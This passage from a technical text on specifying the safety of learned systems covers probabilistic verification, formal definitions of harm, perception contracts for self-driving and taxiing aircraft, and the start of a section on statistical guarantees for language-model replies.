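where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. With no frames left, V is 1. With one frame left it is 0.1, with two 0.01 and with three 0.001.

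The maximum matters when the model includes a choice. Suppose the obstacle comes into view at 50 m, but the first frame may arrive up to 0.1 s later. If the delay is more than 0.03 s, the third frame is too late and the network has only two chances to detect the obstacle. A cautious model treats the delay as the environment's choice, so the checker compares the probability for three frames, 0.001, with that for two, 0.01, and takes the larger. The worst-case probability is ten times the figure from the simpler calculation.

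Most models contain loops, so the checker has to apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle, a method called value iteration. The values start at zero and rise towards the answer, so a tool that stops too early underestimates the failure probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants that address this problem. One of them, interval iteration, also computes an upper bound that falls towards the answer, and a sound limit on the failure probability should use that bound.

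### Independence that nobody wrote down

Now suppose the misses always occur together, because the network fails on a grey lorry against a grey sky and all three frames show the same scene. The network still misses 10% of frames, but the probability that it misses all three is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

A miss rate of 10% per frame is compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 0.1, so someone who knows only this rate, however well they measured it, can prove only that the probability is at most 0.1. Assuming that misses are independent gives a probability of 0.001, which is 100 times lower, but this is a poor assumption for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

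With a camera running at 100 frames a second, 24 frames arrive in time, and the calculation that assumes independence gives a failure probability of 10⁻²⁴. Taking more pictures of the same lorry cannot make a detector that reliable, so the independence assumption must be wrong.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that if two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is at most 1/n². Its example is a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar. But fog can hide an obstacle from a camera and a lidar at once, so their failures may not be independent.

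In a Markov model, the independence assumption is easy to overlook because it does not appear as a formula. The model treats anything its states do not record as a fresh chance event at every step, so if the states record only how many frames remain, the misses are independent. The fix is to add the missing fact to the states, such as whether the network missed the previous frame. If a miss follows a miss with probability 80%, the network misses all three frames with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

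### Probabilities known only within bounds

The 80% would itself come from data, so it would be uncertain. An interval Markov chain gives each probability a range instead of a single value. A robust Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of possible probabilities. This is a way to represent Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned.

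Suilen and colleagues describe the analysis as a game. The controller picks an action, and an opponent, called nature, picks the worst probabilities that the set allows. For a controller that tries to avoid failure, the equation becomes

V(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

If the network misses the first frame with a probability between 5% and 15%, and misses again after a miss with a probability between 50% and 90%, the worst-case probability of missing the first three frames is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.12. PRISM and Storm can both do such calculations. Bounds estimated from a sample may still be wrong, so the result is only as reliable as the statistics behind them.

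The standard algorithms also assume that nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose a system fails if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and then tails, and the probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The true worst case is a fair coin, which gives a failure probability of 0.25. A rectangular analysis lets the bias differ between tosses and gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This limit is sound but more than three times the true value. A designer who gets an implausibly bad result should check whether one unknown quantity appears in several places in the model.

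### Supermartingale certificates

For systems with continuous states and random disturbances, a certificate can replace a grid, much as a barrier function removes the need to compute runs in deterministic systems.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. One example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games and never borrows. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever holding £1,000, because otherwise the expected amount would exceed £1. To prove that a system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, one looks for a function V that behaves like this money:

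V(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state,
V(x) ≥ 1/p for every unsafe state,
E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) for every other state x with V(x) < 1/p,

where x′ is the random next state and E means expected value. For the three independent frames, V can be 1 at the start, 10 after one miss, 100 after two, 1,000 after three and 0 after a detection. The expected next value after the first frame is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as required, and the certificate proves p = 0.001.

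Suppose a car starts within 0.1 m of the centre of its lane and leaves the lane at 1 m. At each step, there is a 50% chance that a gust increases its distance from the centre by 20%; otherwise, the controller halves the distance. If V is the distance divided by 0.1 m, its expected value is multiplied by 0.85 at each step. V starts at no more than 1 and is 10 at the edge of the lane, so the probability that the car ever leaves the lane is at most p = 0.1. The cube of V also works, with a factor of 0.93, and lowers the bound to p = 0.001. The fourth power does not work, because its expected value grows. The strength of the bound therefore depends on the choice of V. The proof also assumes that one gust does not make the next more likely.

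Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues used neural networks to find such functions in 2023. Their certificates prove that a system reaches a target and avoids unsafe states on the way, so V must also fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step, on average, until the system arrives. They trained a controller and a certificate together, using the same cycle of training and checking as for barrier functions, and tested the method on three nonlinear control tasks. Later that year, members of the group published a method that splits a longer task into stages. If each stage succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in which the previous one can end, all three stages of a three-stage task succeed with probability at least 0.97. The bounds can be multiplied without assuming that the stages are independent, because each bound holds whatever happened before.

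*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) treats systems that move in continuous time. Its certificates guarantee success with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so a guarantee of 99.9% needs β = 1,000. According to *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), joint training is limited because a certificate that does not change over time needs a large network, and network verifiers can handle only simple architectures. The paper's method avoids network verification. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) extends the certificate approach to models with unknown parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends it to checks during operation.

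If disturbances never stop and a long enough streak of bad luck always causes failure, the probability of eventual failure is 1, so no certificate can guarantee less. A limit on the probability of failure therefore needs a time span or a target that ends the run. For example, a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each hour has about a 1% chance of failing within 10,000 hours.

### Two definitions of harm

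The braking car's unsafe states are easy to describe. A household robot or a medical adviser can hurt people in too many ways to list, so its designers may want to limit the probability of harm in general. This requires a formal definition of harm, and the two main candidates both use a causal model and a utility. The causal model consists of variables and equations that determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The utility assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person concerned.

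Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility d, the level the person could reasonably expect. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- For some alternative action, choosing the actual one instead caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One can test for causation by comparing what happened with what would have happened under the alternative, sometimes holding some other facts at their actual values. Suppose a careless driver kills a pedestrian whom a second car would have hit a moment later. The pedestrian would have died anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the first driver did not cause the death. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second car did not hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian would have survived had the first driver been careful, so the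 first driver caused the death.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with the result of a default action ā. The harm done by action a with outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)),

where y* runs over the outcomes that might have followed from the default action. In words, harm is the expected loss of utility compared with the default, and it counts only the cases in which the default would have been better.

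Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, too close for its passenger, Bob, to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury, with utility 0.5. If it had driven on, he would have suffered a worse injury, with utility 0. Being uninjured has utility 1, which is also the default utility. By their definition the car harmed Bob, because hitting the fence caused an injury. It did not "strictly" harm him, because the stronger notion of strict harm excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The harm is zero by the definition of Richens and colleagues if driving on is the default action.

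Bob claims he could have swerved past if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert Bob" to the possible actions gives strict harm under the first definition, and making it the default action gives a harm of 0.5 under the second. Neither definition determines whether he could have swerved past, which is the point in dispute.

### A comparison with numbers

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In total, 20% of patients die under either treatment. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) analyses the same case with its own definition, taking a cure as the default and assuming that the effects of the options are independent.

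| Option | Deaths | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Richens and colleagues count Treatment 2 as harming the patients it kills who would have survived untreated, which is 10% of all patients (half of the 20% it kills). They count Treatment 1 as harming no one, because it never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment. Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others, so Treatment 1 harms the patients who die but whom Treatment 2 would have cured (20% × 80% = 16%). They count every death caused by Treatment 2 as harm (20%), including the 4% of patients who would have died whatever the doctor did. The same method gives 46% for no treatment, because 92% of the 50% who die untreated would have survived with at least one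 of the treatments.

The 10% also depends on an independence assumption. A trial can show that 50% of untreated patients and 20% of patients on Treatment 2 die, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. These death rates are compatible with any share of harmed patients from 0 to 20%. A verifier can therefore check a limit on this kind of harm only if it has a causal model or uses the upper end of the range.

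### Harm relative to doing nothing

One way to avoid defining an acceptable world is to require that the system add little risk to the one that exists. In its simplest form, the limit is

P(harmful outcome with the system) − P(harmful outcome without it) ≤ α.

This limit requires only two probabilities, which trials can estimate. However, it lets a system offset the people it harms against the people it saves. Treatment 2 meets the limit even with α = 0 because it cuts deaths from 50% to 20%, although it may kill 10% of patients, who would have lived without it.

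A stricter version limits the counterfactual harm itself. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this idea to systems that narrow the options for an expert classifying cases. Harm occurs when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help. The user sets a limit α, and the method looks for settings that keep the average harm below it. Under certain assumptions, one can estimate or bound this average from data.

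The main objection, from Beckers and colleagues, is that if the default is doing nothing, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which conflicts with medical practice. Richens and colleagues reply that their default is only a point of comparison, like the control group in a trial, and need not be inaction. They also weigh harm against benefit by maximising U − λh, where λ is how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid harm. Treatment 2 then scores higher than no treatment unless λ exceeds 3.

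This reply works for choosing between actions, but not for a fixed limit. A specification that allows at most a 5% probability of harm relative to no treatment forbids Treatment 2 and permits leaving half the patients to die. The braking car has the same problem. If it fails to detect an obstacle and doesn't brake, it has done nothing, so by this standard it has caused no harm. The limit would apply only to false alarms, such as braking for a plastic bag and getting hit from behind. The car's designers need a different baseline, such as an attentive human driver, or a separate limit on collisions.

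Omissions cause trouble for both definitions. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, he is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that she harmed him. Both groups handle this through the default, and both conclude that she did harm him if he was entitled to the clubs. Richens and colleagues then offer a harder case. A soldier is drowning, and one sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, while another will if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have anyway. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, one can hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues avoid this result, but in other cases they have to choose which causal paths to count, and Beckers and colleagues object that they give no principle for choosing.

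A limit on total harm also doesn't restrict who bears it. *Quantifying Harm* contrasts two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of the same poor minority. The paper proposes listing in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, and adding a penalty if the average harm in any of them exceeds the general average by more than a set amount. The list can include small groups of any kind. In a specification, it seems simpler to state a limit for each person or group alongside the limit on the total, though this still leaves out any group that nobody thought to list.

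Dalrymple and colleagues call Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm "an appealing starting point" but admit that it would be very hard to apply in a complex world model. Deciding whether an action caused harm can take time exponential in the number of variables. When there are only a few ways someone could get hurt, as with the braking car, it is better to list them in the specification than to use the word "harm".

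### Who chooses p

A verifier can check whether a system meets a limit p but cannot determine what p should be. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the limit should reflect what society considers an acceptable risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation. They suggest stating it as a curve showing how many accidents of each size are tolerable per year.

In established industries, regulators and standards bodies set numerical limits. Under aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive has treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on members of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For cars, the standard ISO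 26262 sets a target of less than one failure per 100 million hours for the most critical functions, but this target covers random hardware faults, not a neural network that fails to recognise a lorry while its hardware is working.

Comparing such figures with the 0.001 for the braking car requires knowing how often the car relies on the network. Suppose the system only assists a driver, who needs it once in 10,000 hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would then need it 30,000 times a year. It would fail 30 times if the misses are independent and 3,000 times if they always occur together. Even 3,000 failures would be a large improvement on having no automatic brake. In a car without a driver, the network might have to detect an obstacle every hour, and the same 0.001 would mean a failure every 1,000 hours, which would be unacceptable.

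Asking the public does not settle the number either. Beckers and colleagues imagine a car maker whose customers prefer a car that drives at the speed limit, even after learning that a slower one would halve the one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip. They treat such a small risk as zero. People can also exaggerate small risks, as when many Americans switched from flying to driving after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and road deaths rose. Beckers and colleagues can describe both reactions by giving small probabilities more or less weight. But a regulator who copied these weights would set strict limits for unfamiliar dangers and hardly any for familiar ones.

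The available evidence also restricts which limits can be chosen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Showing a rate below one per million miles with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and showing a rate below one per billion hours would take about three billion hours. Limits that strict can only be supported by calculations from the failure rates of separate parts, and those calculations usually assume that the parts fail independently.

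## Specifying safety when the system relies on learned perception

The controller proofs for the braking car treat the distance d as known, although a neural network estimates it from camera images. A proof about the car therefore also needs a statement about the network.

Specifying that the network must report every pedestrian at the right distance requires a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels, which is no easier to write than one for the car in Seshia's question. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) uses the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" to illustrate this gap between what people specify and what a network receives. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with a much plainer scene in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. To list the images that an aircraft's camera might take on a runway,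 they would have had to define every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway.

Designers therefore write the requirement about something else, such as the whole car, the size of the network's errors or its training data, and each of these alternatives requires an assumption.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the whole system, so the specification doesn't have to mention pixels. The requirement for the car stays G (d ≥ 2), where d is the real distance. A perception error then matters only if it causes the car to violate this requirement. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the car still brakes. If the network misses a lorry 150 m away, it has about five more seconds to detect it. If it misses the lorry from 50 m to 45 m, the car ends up too close.

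Let x be the state of the car and the obstacle, e the conditions (fog, light and so on), h the camera and network together, g the controller and f the physics. Each step of the closed loop is then

x_next = f(x, g(h(x, e))).

The system-level requirement restricts only the state x, but proving it also requires a description of h, which maps the state to an image. No equation gives the image of a street in fog, so engineers can only test the loop in a simulator or on the road.

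But they can first check the rest of the system by replacing h with a perfect sensor. If the car is still unsafe, no improvement to the network will make it safe. If the car is safe, they then need to determine how far h can depart from the perfect sensor without making the car unsafe.

### Perception contracts

A contract is a pair of statements: what a component may assume, and what it then guarantees. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois applies the idea to perception. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a map M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates the network may return. It has to meet two conditions:

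- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and all conditions e in E′, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is in R again.

Here R is an invariant that keeps the system safe, and E′ is the range of conditions that the contract covers. Only conformance involves the network. The usual methods for controllers can prove correctness because it does not involve images.

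Suppose the contract for the car allows any estimate between 0.9d and 1.1d. The car must start its braking response at 45.3 m or more, which is the stopping distance plus the 2 m margin. At that point the estimate may be as high as 1.1 × 45.33 ≈ 49.9 m, so the controller has to brake as soon as the estimate falls to 49.9 m. If the designers left the trigger at 45.3 m, the car might not respond until the obstacle was 41.2 m away, and would hit it at 18 km/h. The drawback of the higher trigger is that when the estimate is 10% too low, the car brakes at 55.4 m, ten metres earlier than necessary.

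Both numbers hold only if the network updates its estimate continuously. At ten frames a second, the car can travel another 2 m before the next estimate, which raises the trigger distance to 52.1 m.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the designers can accept a trigger of 60 m and ignore the gap between frames, the contract can allow estimates up to 32% too high. This gives the team that trains the network a numerical target derived from the safety requirement. A percentage alone is not enough, because a network that misses an obstacle has in effect overestimated its distance without limit, which violates any contract of this kind.

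The choice of E′ matters as much as the error bound. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) identifies the states and conditions in which a camera-guided aircraft can land safely and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The analysis can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

The true state x is unknown during a drive, so the controller cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by computing, from an estimate y, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. For the braking car, an estimate of 52 m could come from any true distance between 47.3 and 57.8 m, so the controller would use 47.3 m. They prove that this correction keeps the system inside R if the network conforms to the contract.

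They tested it on cruise control with lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect readings, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used two real networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45, and these runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect readings.

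In the remaining 12, the logs contained true states outside the computed set. Another network had learned to compute these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values. On new scenarios, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten camera frames a second, that would be almost one violation per second. The theorem therefore did not apply to this system, although the correction clearly helped.

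### Replacing the camera and network with error rates

If a network violates its contract, the contract does not quantify the risk, as Watson, Alur and colleagues point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). A probabilistic model can be used to estimate that risk.

The standard example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is heading, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of probabilities. To get the probabilities, they divided the position into five classes and the heading into three, and counted TaxiNet's estimates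 on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows the result for the heading.

| True heading | Images | Network: straight | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates become transition probabilities in a Markov chain that also models the controller and the aircraft. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. A typical query over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. The number of parameters in the network makes no difference, because the Markov chain includes only the network's error rates.

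Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on each image, using rules about the network's internal values that tend to predict a wrong answer. About 82% of the images pass, and the accuracy for heading rises from 70% to 76% on those images. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The check lowered the calculated probability of an error.

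The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see, and that this distribution never changes. Because of the independence assumption, the model leaves out correlated misses. It also assigns zero probability to mistaking left for right because that error never occurred in 2,101 images, although the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% (at 95% confidence).

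Watson and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the choice of images. They split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network gets the heading right in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They built a separate model for each group and calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%.

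| Lighting | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

In the pooled model, the light around the aircraft changes at random at every step. The model's result is ten times the correct figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one. The split by lighting revealed this only because somebody already suspected that lighting mattered, and there may be other conditions that nobody has thought to separate.

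Watson and colleagues give a general rule for when the order of conditions is unknown. Suppose that from any starting distribution in some set, every type of stretch fails with probability at most ε and, if it succeeds, ends with a distribution in that set. Then the probability that at least one of k stretches fails, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) handles uncertainty in the rates by using intervals instead of single values, which gives a lower bound on the probability of safety.

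### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another option is to keep the network and replace only the camera. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Connecting its output to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which existing verifiers can handle. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce.

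*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) used 10,000 training images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. To make the proof feasible, the researchers reduced 200-by-360-pixel colour images to 8-by-16-pixel greyscale ones and trained a smaller generator to imitate the original.

Katz and colleagues estimate how much the generator leaves out by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Small distances are reassuring but not conclusive, because a controller can react strongly to a small change in its input.

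The extra inputs of a GAN have no direct physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of them doesn't show which weather or light it covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses a generator that takes physical quantities such as the lighting, each within a stated range. The verifier lets these quantities take any value in their ranges at every step, so the proof also covers a run in which every frame is bad. The error-rate models of TaxiNet assign such a run a very low probability.

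Akinwande and colleagues applied their method to emergency braking. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the states undecided on a greyscale version of the problem. Their method settled all of them using the same GAN as before. On a colour version, which nobody had reported verifying, it settled more than 80% of the states with the new generator. The settled states include those from which the car fails. The training images again came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for a real system only as far as the generator is faithful to it.

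### Taking the definition from a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a network trained on images together with text, and it can score how well a caption fits a picture. Mavridou and colleagues propose using such scores as the missing definitions. Their example is a rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone:

1. A language model rewrites the English requirement as several candidates in a restricted form of English, in which each sentence has only one meaning.
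2. An engineer accepts or rejects example runs until one candidate is left.
3. A tool translates that candidate into temporal logic, with basic statements such as "on path" and "cone encountered".
4. For each camera image, the vision-language model CLIP compares the picture with a caption for each statement. The statement counts as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4.

A monitor can then check the formula on a sequence of images without anyone labelling them. However, "cone" now means whatever CLIP scores above 0.4, a threshold somebody has to choose, and CLIP is itself a learned component without a specification. If CLIP and the car's network learned from similar photographs, both may fail to detect the grey lorry against the grey sky.

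*Fighting AI with AI* presents ideas but reports no experiments. It acknowledges that these models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. A braking system depends on one such relationship, which is whether the pedestrian is in the car's path. For now, the approach looks more useful for searching recorded video or giving a second opinion than for defining the terms used in a proof.

### Requirements on the data

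Engineers can also specify the data used to train and test the network. In most projects, the labels are the closest thing to a definition of "pedestrian", so the labelling instructions deserve the same review as a formula. Labellers need to be told whether to count someone in a wheelchair, a person half hidden behind a parked van, or a face on a poster.

The data must also cover the conditions of use. Suppose a designer distinguishes three kinds of light, four of weather, two of road and five of obstacle, which makes 120 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, it must be tested on about 300 scenes without a miss. Testing every combination this way requires about 36,000 scenes. Successive frames of one video do not count as separate scenes.

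TaxiNet classified the aircraft's position correctly in 84% of images taken on the centreline, but in only 25% of those taken at the far left and 36% at the far right, where the aircraft most needs a correct estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the better results on the centreline to uneven training data, which came mainly from aircraft following the line.

Mavridou and colleagues suggest measuring the coverage of an unlabelled image set by using a vision-language model to count how many images match captions such as "rain" or "night". A data requirement is easy to audit, but a network can still learn the wrong thing from data that meet it.

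### Scenic and ScenicProver

A Scenic program states test conditions precisely enough for a computer to generate them. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes in which some details are random. Leaving out the lines that load a map and a simulator, a scene for the braking car might look like this:

```
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon', 'ClearSunset')
ego = new Car with speed 20
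lorry = new Truck ahead of ego by Range(50, 80)
```

The first line picks one of three kinds of weather with equal probability. The other lines place the car, which the field calls "ego", and a lorry 50 to 80 m ahead of it. Each run of the program draws a new scene, which a simulator can play out. The program therefore defines a probability distribution, and any failure rate measured with it refers to that distribution. Changing the minimum distance from 50 m to 46 m would give a different rate for the same car.

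Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool on top of Scenic that breaks a system into components, gives each one a contract and combines different kinds of evidence. A component can satisfy its contract in three ways:

- A proof in Lean shows that it always holds.
- Simulated runs give a lower bound on the probability that it holds, at a stated confidence.
- The user assumes a probability and a confidence, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

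If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are correlated. For example, probabilities of at least 99% and 96% give a joint probability of at least 95%. If the evidence for each contract was gathered independently, the confidence in this joint bound is the product of the two confidence levels.

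The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because at most one reading can lie outside that range. A Lean proof of this covers 35% of the scenes without any tests or any specification of the camera.

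The tool can then run all its simulations on the other 65%. After eight hours it established that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave 91.55%, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave 99.81% and whole-system testing gave 99.61%. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

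The gain is real but depends on the assumed guarantees. The case study also contains no camera network. Its simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, so the result cannot support any claim about learned perception. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The median argument seems most useful to a designer, because it shows how a second and third sensor can remove the need to specify the network, at least in some conditions.

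### The next image

None of these methods proves that an error bound measured on data holds for the next image. A proof of conformance for the braking car would have to show that h(x, e) stays within 10% of the true distance for every image the camera could take of every obstacle in E′. The contract was meant to avoid having to describe that set of images. Miao and colleagues concede that any method that learns the bound from data has the same difficulty.

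Measurements can support a weaker claim. If 10,000 independent test images all respect the bound, the violation rate is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At ten frames a second, a rate of 0.03% would mean a violation every five or six minutes of driving. Most would be harmless because the car is rarely close to its trigger distance, but the average rate understates the danger when violations come in clusters.

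The figure also applies only to images from the same distribution as the test set. A scratched lens, a new type of vehicle or the first snow of the year changes that distribution, but the proof stays the same, so engineers can't detect the change from it. A safety argument should therefore state the conformance assumption as a separate claim, with the supporting data and the conditions in which engineers collected them, instead of including it in the theorem.

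### How failure shows in operation

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that checks before deployment are often not enough for systems that rely on learned perception, and that these systems need monitors while they run. Like the controller, a monitor does not know the true distance, but it can still detect some violations when the readings contradict each other.

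Suppose the network reports 80 m. Under the 10% contract, the true distance is between 72.7 and 88.9 m. A tenth of a second later the car has moved 2 m, so the distance to a stationary obstacle must be between 70.7 and 86.9 m. If the network now reports 60 m, the contract implies a distance between 54.5 and 66.7 m. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the readings violated the contract, and the car should slow down without waiting to find out which. Comparing the camera with a radar works the same way.

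This check cannot detect an error that stays the same from frame to frame. If the network misses the grey lorry in every frame, its outputs are consistent, and without another sensor the error may go unnoticed until a collision.

Near misses can reveal such errors earlier, because the distance is easy to reconstruct afterwards. Suppose the car reacts when it estimates that the lorry is 49.9 m away, travels 43.3 m and stops 1 m from it, according to its parking sensors. The lorry was 44.3 m away when the car reacted, so the estimate was almost 13% too high. The error broke both the contract and the 2 m margin. If the manufacturer logs such stops, it can find out that its 10% bound is wrong while the errors are still small enough for the car to stop in time.

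## Specifying the behaviour of language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If a surrounding program turns some of this text into actions, such as sending an email or running code, engineers call the combination an agent. The distance that the braking car's network returns can be compared with the true distance, but no such comparison exists for most of what people want from a language model's text.

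A designer can specify the text a model produces, the actions an agent takes through its tools, or the correctness of a single answer.

### Why harmful advice has no formula

The requirement "the assistant never gives harmful advice" looks like a simple safety property:

G ¬harmful(reply).

The predicate "harmful" is difficult to formalise because the same text can be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. "Two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, up to four times a day" is ordinary advice for a healthy adult, but it is dangerous for a small child or for someone whose cold remedy already contains paracetamol. No formula over the text alone can separate these cases. The formal definitions of harm need a causal model and a utility for each person affected, and nobody has these for everyone who might use a chatbot.

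A list of forbidden phrases is a formal specification, but it restricts wording rather than meaning. Banning "take 20 tablets" also blocks the warning "never take 20 tablets", and still allows "take two tablets every half hour until the evening".

Developers therefore usually replace the predicate with a judge, often a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe. As with CLIP and the traffic cone, this makes the formula checkable, but "harmful" then means whatever the judge labels unsafe.

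### Guaranteeing the form of a reply

Designers can guarantee the form of a reply for every possible prompt. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. Constrained generation adds a filter before the pick, which sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid reply could follow from it. Suppose the car's software asks a language model for a decision in this form:

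```
{"brake": true, "deceleration": 6.0}
```

After the first colon, the filter allows only the beginnings of "true" and "false". After the second, it allows only numbers from 0 to 9. If the filter is correct, the reply cannot give a deceleration of 40 or include a paragraph apologising.

This guarantee holds for any weights, like a proof about the software that runs a network, so the model can still return "false" when there is a lorry ahead.

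The filter can enforce only safety properties, so it cannot guarantee that the reply finishes, which is a liveness property. If a length limit cuts the text off after "brake", the car receives an incomplete answer, which the software has to treat as a failure. The filter can also force a model to pick "true" or "false" when it would otherwise have replied that the image is too dark to judge, so it is wise to allow a third value, "unknown".

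### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

The available guarantees about the meaning of a reply are statistical. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for stating and certifying them. The user describes a distribution of prompts and supplies a judge. The program draws N independent prompts, sends them to the model and counts the k replies that the judge accepts. From N and k it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range that contains the true probability of an acceptable reply with, say, 95% confidence. The method does not use the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret.

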